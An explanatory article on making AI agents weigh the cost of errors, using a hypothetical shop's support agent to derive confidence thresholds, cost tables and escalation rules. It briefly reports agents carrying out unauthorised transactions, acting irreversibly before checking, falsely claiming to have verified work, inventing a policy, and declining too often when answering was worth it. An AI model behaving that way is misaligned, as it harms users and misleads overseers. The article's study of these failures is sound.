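# Designing AI agents to account for the consequences of their erroneous outputs

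## What it means for an agent to weigh the cost of being wrong

An AI agent is software, built around a language model, that answers questions or uses tools to act on someone's behalf. Every agent makes mistakes, and the harm depends heavily on what it was doing at the time. An agent that accounts for its errors needs more certainty before it answers or acts when a mistake would do more harm. If it is not certain enough, it holds back or asks a person.

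A support agent for a hypothetical online shop receives three messages from customers. The first asks for the opening hours of the shop's phone line, the second requests a refund for headphones that the customer says arrived broken, and the third asks the agent to delete the sender's account and everything in it. The agent has a response ready for each message and estimates a 95 percent chance that each response is correct. It can also hand any request to a member of staff, which costs $5 of that person's time. A wrong answer about the phone line leads to one wasted call, a wrong refund decision costs $50, and a wrongly deleted account costs $2,000.

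For the refund, a 5 percent chance of losing 50 dollars is an expected loss of 2.50 dollars, half the 5 dollar cost of a handover, so the agent should decide the case itself. If it were only 85 percent confident, the expected loss would be 7.50 dollars and a person should take over. For the deletion, a 5 percent chance of error means an expected loss of 100 dollars, twenty times the cost of a handover, so the agent should leave the account alone and pass the request to a staff member. A wrong answer about opening hours costs less than 5 dollars, so a handover would lose money even if the agent were guessing.

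This calculation assumes that the staff member gets the case right and that the 95 percent figure is accurate, but either assumption could be wrong.

### Answering and acting

A chatbot that only answers questions causes harm when a reader relies on a wrong answer. The reader might catch the error first, but that check is weak. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, users miss confidently wrong answers and might stop checking altogether once a system is right often enough.

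An agent may act without anyone checking its output. *Agentic AI in the Wild* (Chrysos, Li and colleagues) contrasts static generation, where a system only produces text, with agents that book travel or manage workflows through a sequence of decisions without continuous human oversight. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents hold back when they should, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Agents cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed, so the user was left without a flight even though the agents reported the problem accurately.

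Liu and colleagues sort an agent's tools by what they can do. Lookup tools read records, verify tools check a condition, and commit tools change something. In the shop, opening an order is a lookup, checking that the return period has not run out is a verification, and paying the refund is a commit. Most of the harm from errors comes from commits, but the agent may discover a reason to hold back only during a lookup, for instance when it opens the order and finds that a colleague has already refunded it. In 97 of the benchmark's 263 pairs of tasks, the warning sign appeared only after the agent had begun using its tools. An agent that weighs the risk only when it reads the request will miss these cases, so it has to weigh the risk again before each commit.

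### Confidence, calibration and holding back

Confidence here means the agent's estimate of the probability that its output is correct. Calibration is how closely that estimate matches the results. A calibrated agent is correct on 90 percent of the outputs to which it assigns 90 percent confidence, which can only be judged over many outputs. A calibrated agent can still lack skill. For example, an agent that claims 50 percent confidence on every refund and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Overconfidence is a more common problem, and *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded 22 percent of the time.

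An agent abstains when it declines to answer or act, which leaves the customer where she was. It escalates when it passes the case to a person, which costs the shop 5 dollars but gets her a decision. Liu and colleagues count an agent as abstaining only if it ends by openly refusing or asking for clarification. Stopping partway without saying so does not count, and neither does carrying out the critical action while voicing doubts about it. By that standard, a support agent that deletes the account and adds that the customer may want to double-check has not abstained.

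Abstaining too often is also a failure. Liu and colleagues therefore build their tasks in pairs that differ by a single change, so that the agent should act on one version and abstain on the other. They give credit only if the agent gets both right, so an agent that always abstains or always acts scores zero.

### Three abilities that come apart

To hold back at the right moment, an agent must be able to estimate how likely its output is to be wrong, know what the error would cost, and choose in line with both. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. If the shop's agent is perfectly calibrated but has no cost figures, it will delete accounts at 95 percent confidence as readily as it pays refunds. If it has the figures but is 99.9 percent confident when it should be 95 percent confident, it will correctly calculate an expected loss of 2 dollars from the wrong confidence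 and delete the account when it should have held back.

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) separated the decision whether to answer from the task of answering. They gave six language models multiple-choice questions and a scoring rule that added points for a correct answer, deducted points for a wrong one, and gave zero for declining. In the most extreme version, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could only lose by answering. The models still declined only 6 to 42 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a simple gamble that had the same payoffs, the models declined 93 to 99 percent of the time. The models could weigh the odds when they had nothing else to do, but mostly failed to when they also had to answer a question and judge their own answer.

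Models also erred by being too cautious. In one response that Wu and colleagues reproduce, a model had 95 percent confidence in its answer, with a gain of 1 point if it was right and a loss of 8 if it was wrong. Answering was worth 0.55 points on average (0.95 minus 0.40), yet its stated reasoning was that the possible loss outweighed the gain. The percentages are historical, since these models date from 2024.

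A later study, *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), also separates a model's estimate of its own accuracy from the accuracy it requires before acting. It tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and let each model either go ahead with its prediction or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the models' behaviour to infer each one's estimate of its own accuracy and the accuracy at which it switched from mostly escalating to mostly going ahead. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model from Mistral, behaved as if it were right 97 percent of the time, although no model in the study averaged above 80. Even so, the fitted trend had it escalating more often than not at perfect accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80 percent on average, close to its actual 78, and tended to go ahead on anything above about 53 percent.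 A shop that looked only at average self-assessment would choose GPT-5-mini, and would get an agent with a default threshold the shop had not set, willing to act when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Whether that is a fault depends on the costs, which these baseline tests did not state.

General competence does not give a model the missing ability either. Across the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, skill at the tasks was largely independent of skill at abstaining. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both halves of a pair correctly 59.5 percent of the time.

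Knowing the cost is the ability these experiments examine least. Wu and colleagues wrote the payoffs into the prompt, and when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju included costs at all, they stated them as a ratio. Real support messages don't include such figures. A deletion request may not show that the account belongs to a bookkeeper who keeps three years of invoices there. Somebody has to find that out beforehand or give the agent a way to look it up.

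### Who bears the loss

The loss from a wrong output can fall on the user, a third party, the deployer or the developer. The developer trains the model, and the deployer, here the shop, offers users an agent built on it.

An agent's errors often harm its users first. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a test by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, in which Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. A parent who followed that advice would have gone through needless stress and expense. Errors can also harm people who never used the system. Axios cites a Yale study in which AI-written clinical notes often left out details such as how long a symptom had lasted, which puts the patient at risk if nobody restores them. The deployer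 can lose money too, as Air Canada did when a Canadian tribunal made it compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. The developer is furthest from the harm and may lose nothing unless a contract or a court holds it liable or a customer leaves.

In the cost model of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the human who delegates the task bears both the consequences of an error and the work an escalation creates. A language model has no money or job to lose, so its outputs will reflect the consequences of an error only if something else makes them do so.

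Developers can use training or written instructions to make an agent careful with consequential actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both. OpenAI trained the model to be careful with such actions and also gave it a written confirmation policy that tells it when to stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources to invite mistakes. Without the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8 percent for Astra. With the policy, the rates were 7.4 and 4.3 percent. These are a developer's own figures on deliberately hard cases, so they are a poor guide to daily use. The comparison is still useful to deployers because, in these tests, the older model with the policy did nearly as well as the newer one without it.

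The software around the model can also guard against errors, however confident the model is. In the default mode of the customer-service benchmark in *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent can only draft an action, and a separate program submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. The shop could handle deletions the same way. But a person has to decide that deletions need this safeguard, and has to put the 2,000 dollars into the system. That person has less reason to do either if the shop never hears from the customers it has harmed.

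### Error, deception and forbidden goals

This section is about honest error, in which an agent pursues its user's task within the rules but gets it wrong. Deception, in which the agent misrepresents what it did or knows, is a different fault, and OpenAI measures the two separately. It measures factual error by rerunning conversations in which users flagged mistakes. It measures deception by counting, among other things, how often a model falsely reports that it completed or verified something, and how often it fails to mention that its search tool was unavailable. Pursuing a forbidden goal, such as helping a user commit fraud, is a third kind of fault. Liu and colleagues distinguish refusing malicious requests from the question they study, which is when to abandon a well-meant request.

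The three problems can look alike from outside, since a deleted account is gone whatever the reason, but they call for different remedies. Weighing the consequences of an error depends on the agent reporting its confidence honestly. If an agent misreports its own work, the confidence estimate will be false, and setting a higher penalty for errors will not correct it.

An agent can also make an honest error that does not show in the result. Yu and colleagues describe two agents that file the same bank dispute, one of which leaves out a notice that US rules require in that case. They ran seven models through 120 simulated customer-service tasks. Of the 840 runs, 69.3 percent reached the right result, but only 13.8 percent did so while meeting the benchmark's procedural requirements. The exact share should be read with some caution, because none of the seven was among the newest flagship models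 and another language model did part of the grading. A deployer in a regulated industry should still count a skipped notice as an error and weigh its consequences separately.

### How often current systems are wrong

Error rates depend heavily on the questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

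Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall with hard questions about business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Most grading rewards guessing, but this test deducts points for wrong answers and not for declining to answer. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68 percent of the questions correctly. The other 32 percent includes partial answers and refusals as well as wrong answers. It also overstates how often a user would encounter a failure in ordinary use, because the test excludes questions that models already found easy.

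Fable's published net score was 46. If that is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scale suggests, it got about 22 questions in a hundred wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and gave a wrong answer to only 11 percent of the questions it didn't get right. By the same calculation, it got about 59 questions in a hundred right and 5 wrong, and left most of the rest unanswered.

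The shop's choice between Fable and Carbon should depend on how much an error costs. Suppose, for illustration, that its customers' questions were as hard as these and that every question the chosen system got neither right nor wrong went to staff, at 5 dollars each. If each error cost 50 dollars, handling a hundred questions would cost about 1,150 dollars with Fable and a little over 400 with Carbon. If each error cost 1 dollar, the total would be about 70 dollars with Fable and nearly 190 with Carbon.

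## Estimating what each kind of error costs

Even a model that detects a missing cost can't supply the figure, so someone at the shop has to estimate the 50 and 2,000 dollars beforehand. Engineers do similar work on machinery, called failure mode and effects analysis. PTC's *US MIL-STD-1629* outlines a 1980 US military standard for it, in which engineers study how each part's failure would affect the whole system and classify the failures by severity. They assess the probability of each failure in a separate step. This separation suits an agent too, because the chance of error changes with every request, while the shop can estimate the cost of a wrong deletion in advance.

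### Listing the errors and following them

The shop first lists what its agent can produce: statements about policy, refund decisions, changes to accounts and messages passed on to staff. Then it lists how each can go wrong. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes a failure that involves no false statements. A customer writes "I dispute this transaction" and the chatbot replies politely and accurately, but the message never reaches the people who handle disputes.

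An agent can complete a task and still cause harm, so a list of errors drawn only from failed tasks would miss all such cases. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents cause unintended harm while completing harmless tasks. On average, the agents completed over 95 percent of the tasks but completed only 37 percent safely. The benchmark deliberately uses tasks that invite this failure, so the rate of harm in everyday use should be lower.

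The next step is to work out who each error hurts. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, measures harm by replaying a fixed set of later events on whatever the agent left behind and counting the share that fail. The shop could do the same after a test deletion, using a warranty claim, a subscription renewal and a request for an old invoice. The harm also depends on who the customer is. The rubric in *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has graders score the severity of a harm and, separately, how likely it is to happen to the particular user. Advice to take on major debt gets the highest likelihood score if the user has no income.

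### The shop's cost table

The cost of an error has five parts: direct loss, repair work, harm to third parties, legal exposure and lost trust. The figures below are invented averages in dollars. For a cost that arises only some of the time, the cell shows its probability multiplied by its amount.

| Error | Direct loss | Repair work | Third parties | Legal exposure | Lost trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
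| Wrong phone-line hours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refund paid but not owed | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Refund owed but refused | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 56 |
| Account wrongly deleted | 500 | 600 | 200 | 400 | 300 | 2,000 |

The average refund is 40 dollars. If the agent pays a refund the shop didn't owe, the shop loses the 40 dollars and spends another 4 on bookkeeping, for a total of 44. If the agent refuses a refund the shop did owe, three customers in four complain and get their money after 16 dollars of staff work, which averages 12 dollars per wrong refusal. The fourth gives up and loses 40 dollars, which adds an average of 10. The shop doesn't subtract the 40 dollars it keeps in that case, because the money belongs to the customer. One wrongly refused customer in ten goes to her bank, which charges the shop a 40 dollar fee and adds an average of 4. A wrong refusal therefore costs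 26 dollars on average. If the two kinds of error are equally common, a wrong refund decision costs 35 dollars on average.

Lost trust is the hardest part to estimate. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) estimates that Uber riders spent 5 to 10 percent less on the platform after a late trip if nobody apologised. The shop expects to earn 300 dollars from a typical customer over the coming years, and 10 percent of that is the 30 dollars in the table. This is a rough guess, since a refused refund is not a late ride and the study followed riders for only three months. The study also tested ways to repair trust, in an experiment covering 1.5 million riders. A 5 dollar coupon after a bad trip raised later spending by more than the coupon cost, while an apology without one did little and sometimes backfired.

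In the deletion case, nine in ten accounts belong to private customers, who each lose about 100 dollars in store credit and warranty records. The rest belong to businesses such as the bookkeeper's, which each spend 4,100 dollars reconstructing three years of invoices. The average direct loss is 500 dollars per account. The bookkeeper's clients lose another 2,000 dollars while they wait for their records, which adds an average of 200 dollars across all accounts. Staff spend ten hours at 60 dollars an hour trying to restore the data, and one case in twenty leads to an 8,000 dollar claim. The company also loses the customer permanently.

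The average is 2,000 dollars, but the same figures give 1,400 dollars for a private account and 7,400 for a business one. If the agent can look up the account type, it should use the figure for that type.

Unnecessary caution also costs money. Each needless escalation takes 5 dollars of staff time and, if staff already have more cases than they can handle, delays someone else's case. Refusing a request without handing it over to staff can cost far more. If the agent does this with a valid refund request, the cost is 56 dollars, the same as for a customer who was wrongly refused. Delay usually costs little, but it can be expensive. If a customer wants her account deleted because a thief has got into it, and the thief spends 150 dollars of her store credit before staff reply the next morning, the escalation has cost 155 dollars.

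### Ranking harms that have no price

When the shop has no figure to start from, a common solution is to sort harms into categories. The US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, as set out in a presentation from NDIA, a defence-industry association, puts a death and a loss of more than 10 million dollars in the same "catastrophic" category. Categories are quick to use but coarse. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent's rule violations a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst counts four times as much as the mildest, but in the shop's table a wrong deletion costs a thousand times as much as wrong phone-line hours.

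People use a finer rating scale, say from 1 to 9, inconsistently. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked crowd workers to rate, on a nine-point scale, how positive or negative English words and phrases were. Workers who rated the same term again changed their answer 37 percent of the time.

Best-Worst Scaling avoids the numbers. Each judge sees four cases and picks only the most and the least harmful. Suppose the shop shows ten judges these four errors:

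- **Address:** the agent gives a customer's home address to another customer.
- **Accusation:** it accuses an honest customer of fraud.
- **Purchase:** it tells a man that his wife has bought a pregnancy test.
- **Widow:** it insists that a widow's dead husband must confirm a request himself.

Their choices are as follows.

| Most harmful | Least harmful | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Widow | 4 |
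| Address | Accusation | 1 |
| Address | Purchase | 1 |
| Accusation | Widow | 1 |
| Purchase | Widow | 1 |
| Widow | Address | 2 |

Picking the most and least harmful of four errors settles five of the six possible pairwise comparisons. A judge who picks the address as most harmful and the widow as least has ranked the address above the other three and the widow below the accusation and the purchase, but has not ranked those last two against each other.

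The quickest way to score each case is to subtract the percentage of judges who picked it as least harmful from the percentage who picked it as most harmful. The address case scores 40 (60 minus 20), the accusation and purchase cases score 0, and the widow case scores -40.

In a Bradley-Terry model, each case has a positive weight, and the chance that a judge places case A above case B is A's weight divided by the sum of both weights. Eight judges placed the address above the widow and two placed it below, which fits weights of 4 and 1. Of the nine judges whose choices determine the order of the address and the accusation, six put the address higher, so the accusation gets a weight of 2. The purchase also gets 2. These votes fit the model exactly, but real votes rarely do, so a program looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

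With more cases, each one has to appear in several different sets of four so that cases in different sets can be compared. Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite a rule of thumb of one and a half to two sets per case, or 60 to 80 sets for 40 kinds of error. In their own experiment, they measured consistency by splitting the judgments in half and checking whether both halves ranked the terms alike. Best-Worst Scaling was as consistent as the rating scale with 30 percent as many judgments. However, they studied the tone of words, and judging harm also requires people to imagine the consequences.

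The scale cannot give absolute amounts. Weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1 predict the same choices as 400, 200, 200 and 100, so someone has to fix the unit. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applied the method to 15,000 questions, simply set the cost of the median question at 2. The shop could instead include a case with a known price, such as a wrong refund decision, and scale the others to it.

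A weight of 4 against 1 means that judges picked one case over the other four times as often, not that it did four times the harm. If all ten judges had agreed that the address case was slightly worse than the widow case, the model's ratio would have tended towards infinity. The ranking is more reliable than the ratios, and the shop should check any resulting dollar figure against cases it knows.

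### Errors that repeat

The table shows the cost of one error that affects one customer. Suppose an outdated help page leads the agent to tell customers they have 14 days to return electronics when they have 30. Each customer who hears this loses 20 dollars on average. If 400 customers a day ask and staff notice the error after five days, 2,000 customers will have lost a total of 40,000 dollars. If staff had noticed after one day, the loss would have been 8,000 dollars.

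How soon anyone notices depends on the error. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund knows at once and can complain, which is why the direct loss in the table is 10 dollars rather than 40. Customers who are told the wrong return period have no reason to doubt it, so few complain, and the shop's records will make these errors look rarer than they are. Chubb, an insurer, says that incidents involving AI can unfold faster than a company responds.

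The 2,000 wrong answers are correlated because they all depend on the same page. Suppose each answer had a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the answers failed independently, the shop could expect about 20 wrong ones, at a cost of 400 dollars, and would almost never see more than 40. If they all depend on the same page, there is a 99 percent chance that every answer is right and a 1 percent chance that every answer is wrong, which would cost the shop 40,000 dollars. The average loss is 400 dollars either way, but a small shop may not survive many losses of 40,000 dollars.

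Correlation also changes what is worth checking. A 1 percent chance of losing 20 dollars is an expected loss of 20 cents, so paying a person 5 dollars to check each answer would be wasteful. Paying 5 dollars once to confirm the answer and then reusing it removes an expected loss of 400 dollars. The shop should therefore estimate the expected loss from the policy statement as a whole, not from each message that repeats it.

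A wrong statement can also do damage beyond the people who receive it. In *A customer support AI went rogue*, Goldman (2025) describes how the support bot of Cursor, a coding assistant, invented a login policy to explain why a user kept getting logged out. The user posted about it online, the story spread among developers, and reports of cancelled subscriptions followed. According to the commentary on Mondaq, a company that learns of one wrong answer may also have to find out who else received it. This adds to the repair work.

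Insurance may not cover the total. According to the lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, losses from a single system fault could count as one claim or many under a professional liability policy. If the shop had to bear the first 1,000 dollars of every claim, a single claim for 40,000 dollars would pay out 39,000, but 2,000 claims for 20 dollars each would pay nothing. The same fault can also hit many companies that rely on one model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of 400 or 500 million dollars at one company but not a thousand losses at once.

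### Objections to pricing harm

Putting a price on a harm implies that a large enough benefit would make it acceptable. Many people would reject that tradeoff for an agent that might give a woman's address to a violent ex-partner, however much staff time it saved. The usual reply is to forbid such outputs and leave them out of the calculation. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of the overall average when they score agents and treat it as a hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent could still average well.

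The shop could enforce such a limit by giving its agent no access to addresses. Customers who want to check where a parcel is going would then have to wait for a person, who could make the same mistake. If the limit is only a written instruction, the agent still has to recognise the forbidden case, and it can get that wrong too. Someone also has to decide which harms to forbid, which probably requires weighing how bad each harm is against the drawbacks of the ban. Hard limits therefore reduce the need to estimate how bad each error is, but do not remove it.

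A cost estimate based on past errors can miss rare catastrophes. Suppose one wrong deletion in 10,000 spreads to the whole customer database and costs 10 million dollars. That possibility adds 1,000 dollars to the expected cost of each wrong deletion. Yet a shop that reviewed 1,000 past wrong deletions would have about a 90 percent chance of finding no such case, and it would then leave its estimate at 2,000 dollars.

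A shop that cannot estimate the chance of a disaster can still limit the damage. If its software allows at most 20 deletions a day and someone reviews them every evening, a day's errors would cost 148,000 dollars even if all 20 accounts belonged to businesses, at an average of 7,400 dollars each. That estimate is useful, but the loss could be higher because one of the accounts might be worth far more than the average to its owner. Worst-case planning also has a limit: an agent that planned for the worst every time would do nothing, because almost any action could end in disaster if enough else went wrong.

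Deployers also tend to leave out other people's losses. Of the 2,000 dollars lost to a wrong deletion, the customer and her clients bear 700, so a shop that counted only its own losses would estimate 1,300. Outside review can correct for this, and Canada's federal government requires a form of it for its own automated decisions. Departments answer 65 questions about risk in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, including how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, and the tool assigns each project one of four impact levels. Projects at the upper three levels must undergo peer review (Government of Canada, 2025).

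However, the department that commissions the review also selects the reviewers, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* only recommends involving affected groups where possible. Under the questionnaire's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score, so a department that never looked into a harm can get a lower rating than one that looked and found it.

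## Setting the confidence an agent needs before it answers or acts

Once the shop knows what each kind of error costs, it can work out how confident its agent must be before acting. The first example compared an expected loss with the 5 dollars a handover costs, and a short formula generalises that comparison.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the agent's confidence that its output is correct. A correct output gains G, a wrong one costs C, and escalating costs H. If the agent acts, it gains G with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so acting is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average. Escalating is worth −H. Acting is at least as good as escalating when pG − (1 − p)C ≥ −H. Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + C) ≥ C − H, so the agent should act when

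p ≥ (C − H) / (G + C)

The shop measures its costs relative to a correctly handled request, so a correct output earns nothing extra and G is 0. The threshold is then 1 − H/C, which is 1 − 5/50 = 0.90 for refunds and 1 − 5/2,000 = 0.9975 for account deletions. The agent may decide a refund with up to a 1 in 10 chance of error, but may delete an account only if that chance is at most 1 in 400. For the phone-line hours, the threshold is negative, so the agent should always answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that 1 − H/C is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when confidence is calibrated.

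The more detailed figures in the cost table give a threshold of 0.89 for paying a refund and 0.91 for refusing one. For deletions, the threshold is 0.9964 for a private account and 0.9993 for a business account.

Tests of language models often award 1 point for a correct answer, deduct a penalty lambda for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. Then G is 1, C is lambda and H is 0, so the threshold is lambda/(1 + lambda). A penalty of 1 makes it 0.5, and a penalty of 9 makes it 0.9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) starts from the threshold and derives the scores from it. If the threshold is 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, which is the same rule on a different scale, with lambda equal to about 5.7.

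A threshold can also be far below one half. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) considers decisions in which wrongly holding back also has a cost. It sets the threshold by dividing the cost of acting wrongly by the sum of the two costs. Suppose the shop's agent can freeze an account that a thief may have entered. Freezing an honest customer's account costs 30 dollars in complaints, and failing to freeze a stolen one costs 150. The threshold is 30/180, or about 0.17, so the agent should freeze any account that is more likely than that to be stolen, even though most freezes near the threshold will be unnecessary.

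A deployer that counts a gain for correct outputs has to decide whether a handover also earns that gain. In *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, a paper on voice agents, Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) assume that asking the user leads to the same gain, minus a small penalty for effort. This makes the threshold 1 − H/(G + C). With a gain (G) of 1, a loss from an error (C) of 1 and a penalty for asking (H) of 0.3, their threshold is 0.85. If asking earned no gain, it would be 0.35. In the shop example, G is 0, so both assumptions give the same threshold.

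The threshold falls as escalation becomes dearer:

| Cost of escalating (dollars) | Threshold for refunds | Threshold for deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.9975 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.9875 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.975 |

If a handover costs 50 dollars, as much as a wrong refund decision, the agent should decide every refund itself. In the earlier case of the thief who spends a customer's store credit overnight, escalating the deletion costs 155 dollars. That lowers the threshold to 92.25 percent, so 95 percent confidence is now enough to delete without escalating. A fraudster could exploit this by claiming an emergency, so the agent should also consider whether the claim makes the request less likely to be genuine.

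*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) shows that the expected loss from a wrong choice grows in proportion to the distance between confidence and threshold. In the shop, that loss is C times the distance. Deciding a refund at 0.88 confidence loses 1 dollar on average, while deleting an account at 0.95 confidence loses 95 dollars.

### Where the rule comes from

Chow derived the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases in pattern recognition in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* attributes to him a loss-based version, in which a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from abstaining. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Elkan handled errors of unequal severity by tabulating the loss for each combination of prediction and truth, then choosing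 the prediction with the lowest expected loss.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. In a passage that Wavell quotes, Rudner says we need much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that a scientist's job is only to assign the probability. An agent can follow Jeffrey's division of labour, with the model supplying the probability p and the deployer's software holding C and H.

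### Executing, asking or refusing

Some requests call for neither action nor a handover. A customer who writes "please remove me" may mean her account or the newsletter, and a question would settle it. If the sender isn't the account's owner, the agent should refuse. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, extends the rule to this choice for robots that take spoken or written instructions. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and Derner sets a cost for each response to each kind:

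| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2 because a person who insists may talk the robot into it.

The robot estimates the probability of each kind of instruction, calculates the expected loss from each response and picks the response with the lowest. Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. The expected loss is 20(1 − p) for executing and p + 2(1 − p) for asking, so executing is better when p is above 18/19, about 0.95. The expected loss for refusing is 4p, which is the lowest of the three when p is below 2/5. Between the two thresholds, the robot should ask. If the instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot should execute when p is above 5/6 and otherwise ask, because refusing has a higher loss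 than asking for both kinds. If the instruction is either clear or infeasible, the robot should execute when p is above 2/3.

With all four kinds possible, a small shift in their probabilities can change the decision. At 90 percent clear, 6 percent ambiguous, 3 percent infeasible and 1 percent unsafe, the average penalty is 0.59 for executing and 0.95 for asking. If 4 percentage points move from clear to unsafe, the penalties become 1.39 for executing and 0.99 for asking, so the robot should ask. Raising the penalty for an unsafe execution above 20 would produce more questions but no more refusals, since that penalty doesn't affect the comparison between asking and refusing.

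In Derner's method, CATWAY, a language model classifies each instruction ten times and rates its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A regression fitted on 432 household instructions turns these answers into probabilities. Derner tested three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. On new household instructions, CATWAY's average cost was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 when the models chose what to do with the cost table in their prompt and 0.83 when they chose without it. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, but it also executed only 72 percent of the clear household ones, compared with 92 percent for models that chose without the table.

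The advantage shrank in two new robot settings outside the household. CATWAY's decisions had significantly lower costs than those of the prompt with the cost table in only two of the six model set-ups, and CATWAY needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one. Derner also defined the 120 candidate versions and the rule for choosing among them after he had seen test results, and no robot carried out any of the instructions. The study is better evidence for keeping costs in an explicit table than for this way of estimating the probabilities.

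It also shows a practical problem with thresholds, which need confidence figures that differ from case to case. When Derner used only the ten classifications, two of the six set-ups never executed a clear instruction. Their ten answers nearly always agreed, so almost every instruction classified as clear got the same confidence, which was below the threshold. In the new settings, one of these set-ups, Google's Gemma 4 without reasoning, classified 42 instructions as clear in all ten answers. It was right every time, but the robot would still have asked about all 42.

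### When a check is worth its price

An agent can often gather more information before it acts or escalates. A check is worthwhile if the loss from the check itself plus the expected loss from the decision afterwards is lower than the expected loss from the best decision now.

Suppose the shop's agent is 85 percent confident that it should pay for the broken headphones, so its best choice for now is to hand over the case, which costs 5 dollars. It could first buy a damage report from the courier for 1 dollar. In 80 cases out of 100, the report supports the customer and confidence rises to 98 percent, so the agent pays, with an expected loss of 1 dollar. In the other 20, confidence drops to 33 percent and the agent hands over the case for 5 dollars. The average cost after the report is 1.80 dollars, or 2.80 dollars including the price of the report. Since handing over the case immediately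 costs 5 dollars, the shop should buy the report at any price below 3.20 dollars.

A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose an agent is 95 percent confident that deleting an account is correct. A check that could raise its confidence to 99 percent at most would be wasted, because the agent would still have to escalate. A login code that raised confidence to 99.9 percent could be worth sending, because deleting the account would then have an expected loss of 2 dollars, compared with 5 dollars for escalating.

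Waiting is another way to gather information. A customer on the phone may say "fifty, sorry, fifteen", and an agent that acts on the first number gets the order wrong. Latif and colleagues recommend waiting only while the expected benefit of listening longer exceeds the harm of the delay. In their simulation, when the agent waited for the end of the sentence before risky actions, it acted on words the speaker then corrected in 2.4 percent of cases, down from 38.6 percent. Waiting added 0.44 seconds. They did not confirm this on recorded speech.

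*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a language model makes better decisions about gathering information when given the relevant probabilities. The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three tasks.

The first was a game with three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could commit to a box or first open one to check it, which shrank the prize by a known factor. If each check shrank the prize to 60 percent of its value, the model should commit to any box with more than a 60 percent chance of holding it, since checking first could never earn more than 60 percent of the original prize. The model followed the researchers' reference strategy in 23 percent of games when it wasn't given the probabilities for the boxes, and in 94 percent when it was given them and could reason before answering. With the probabilities but no reasoning, it followed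 the strategy in 20 percent.

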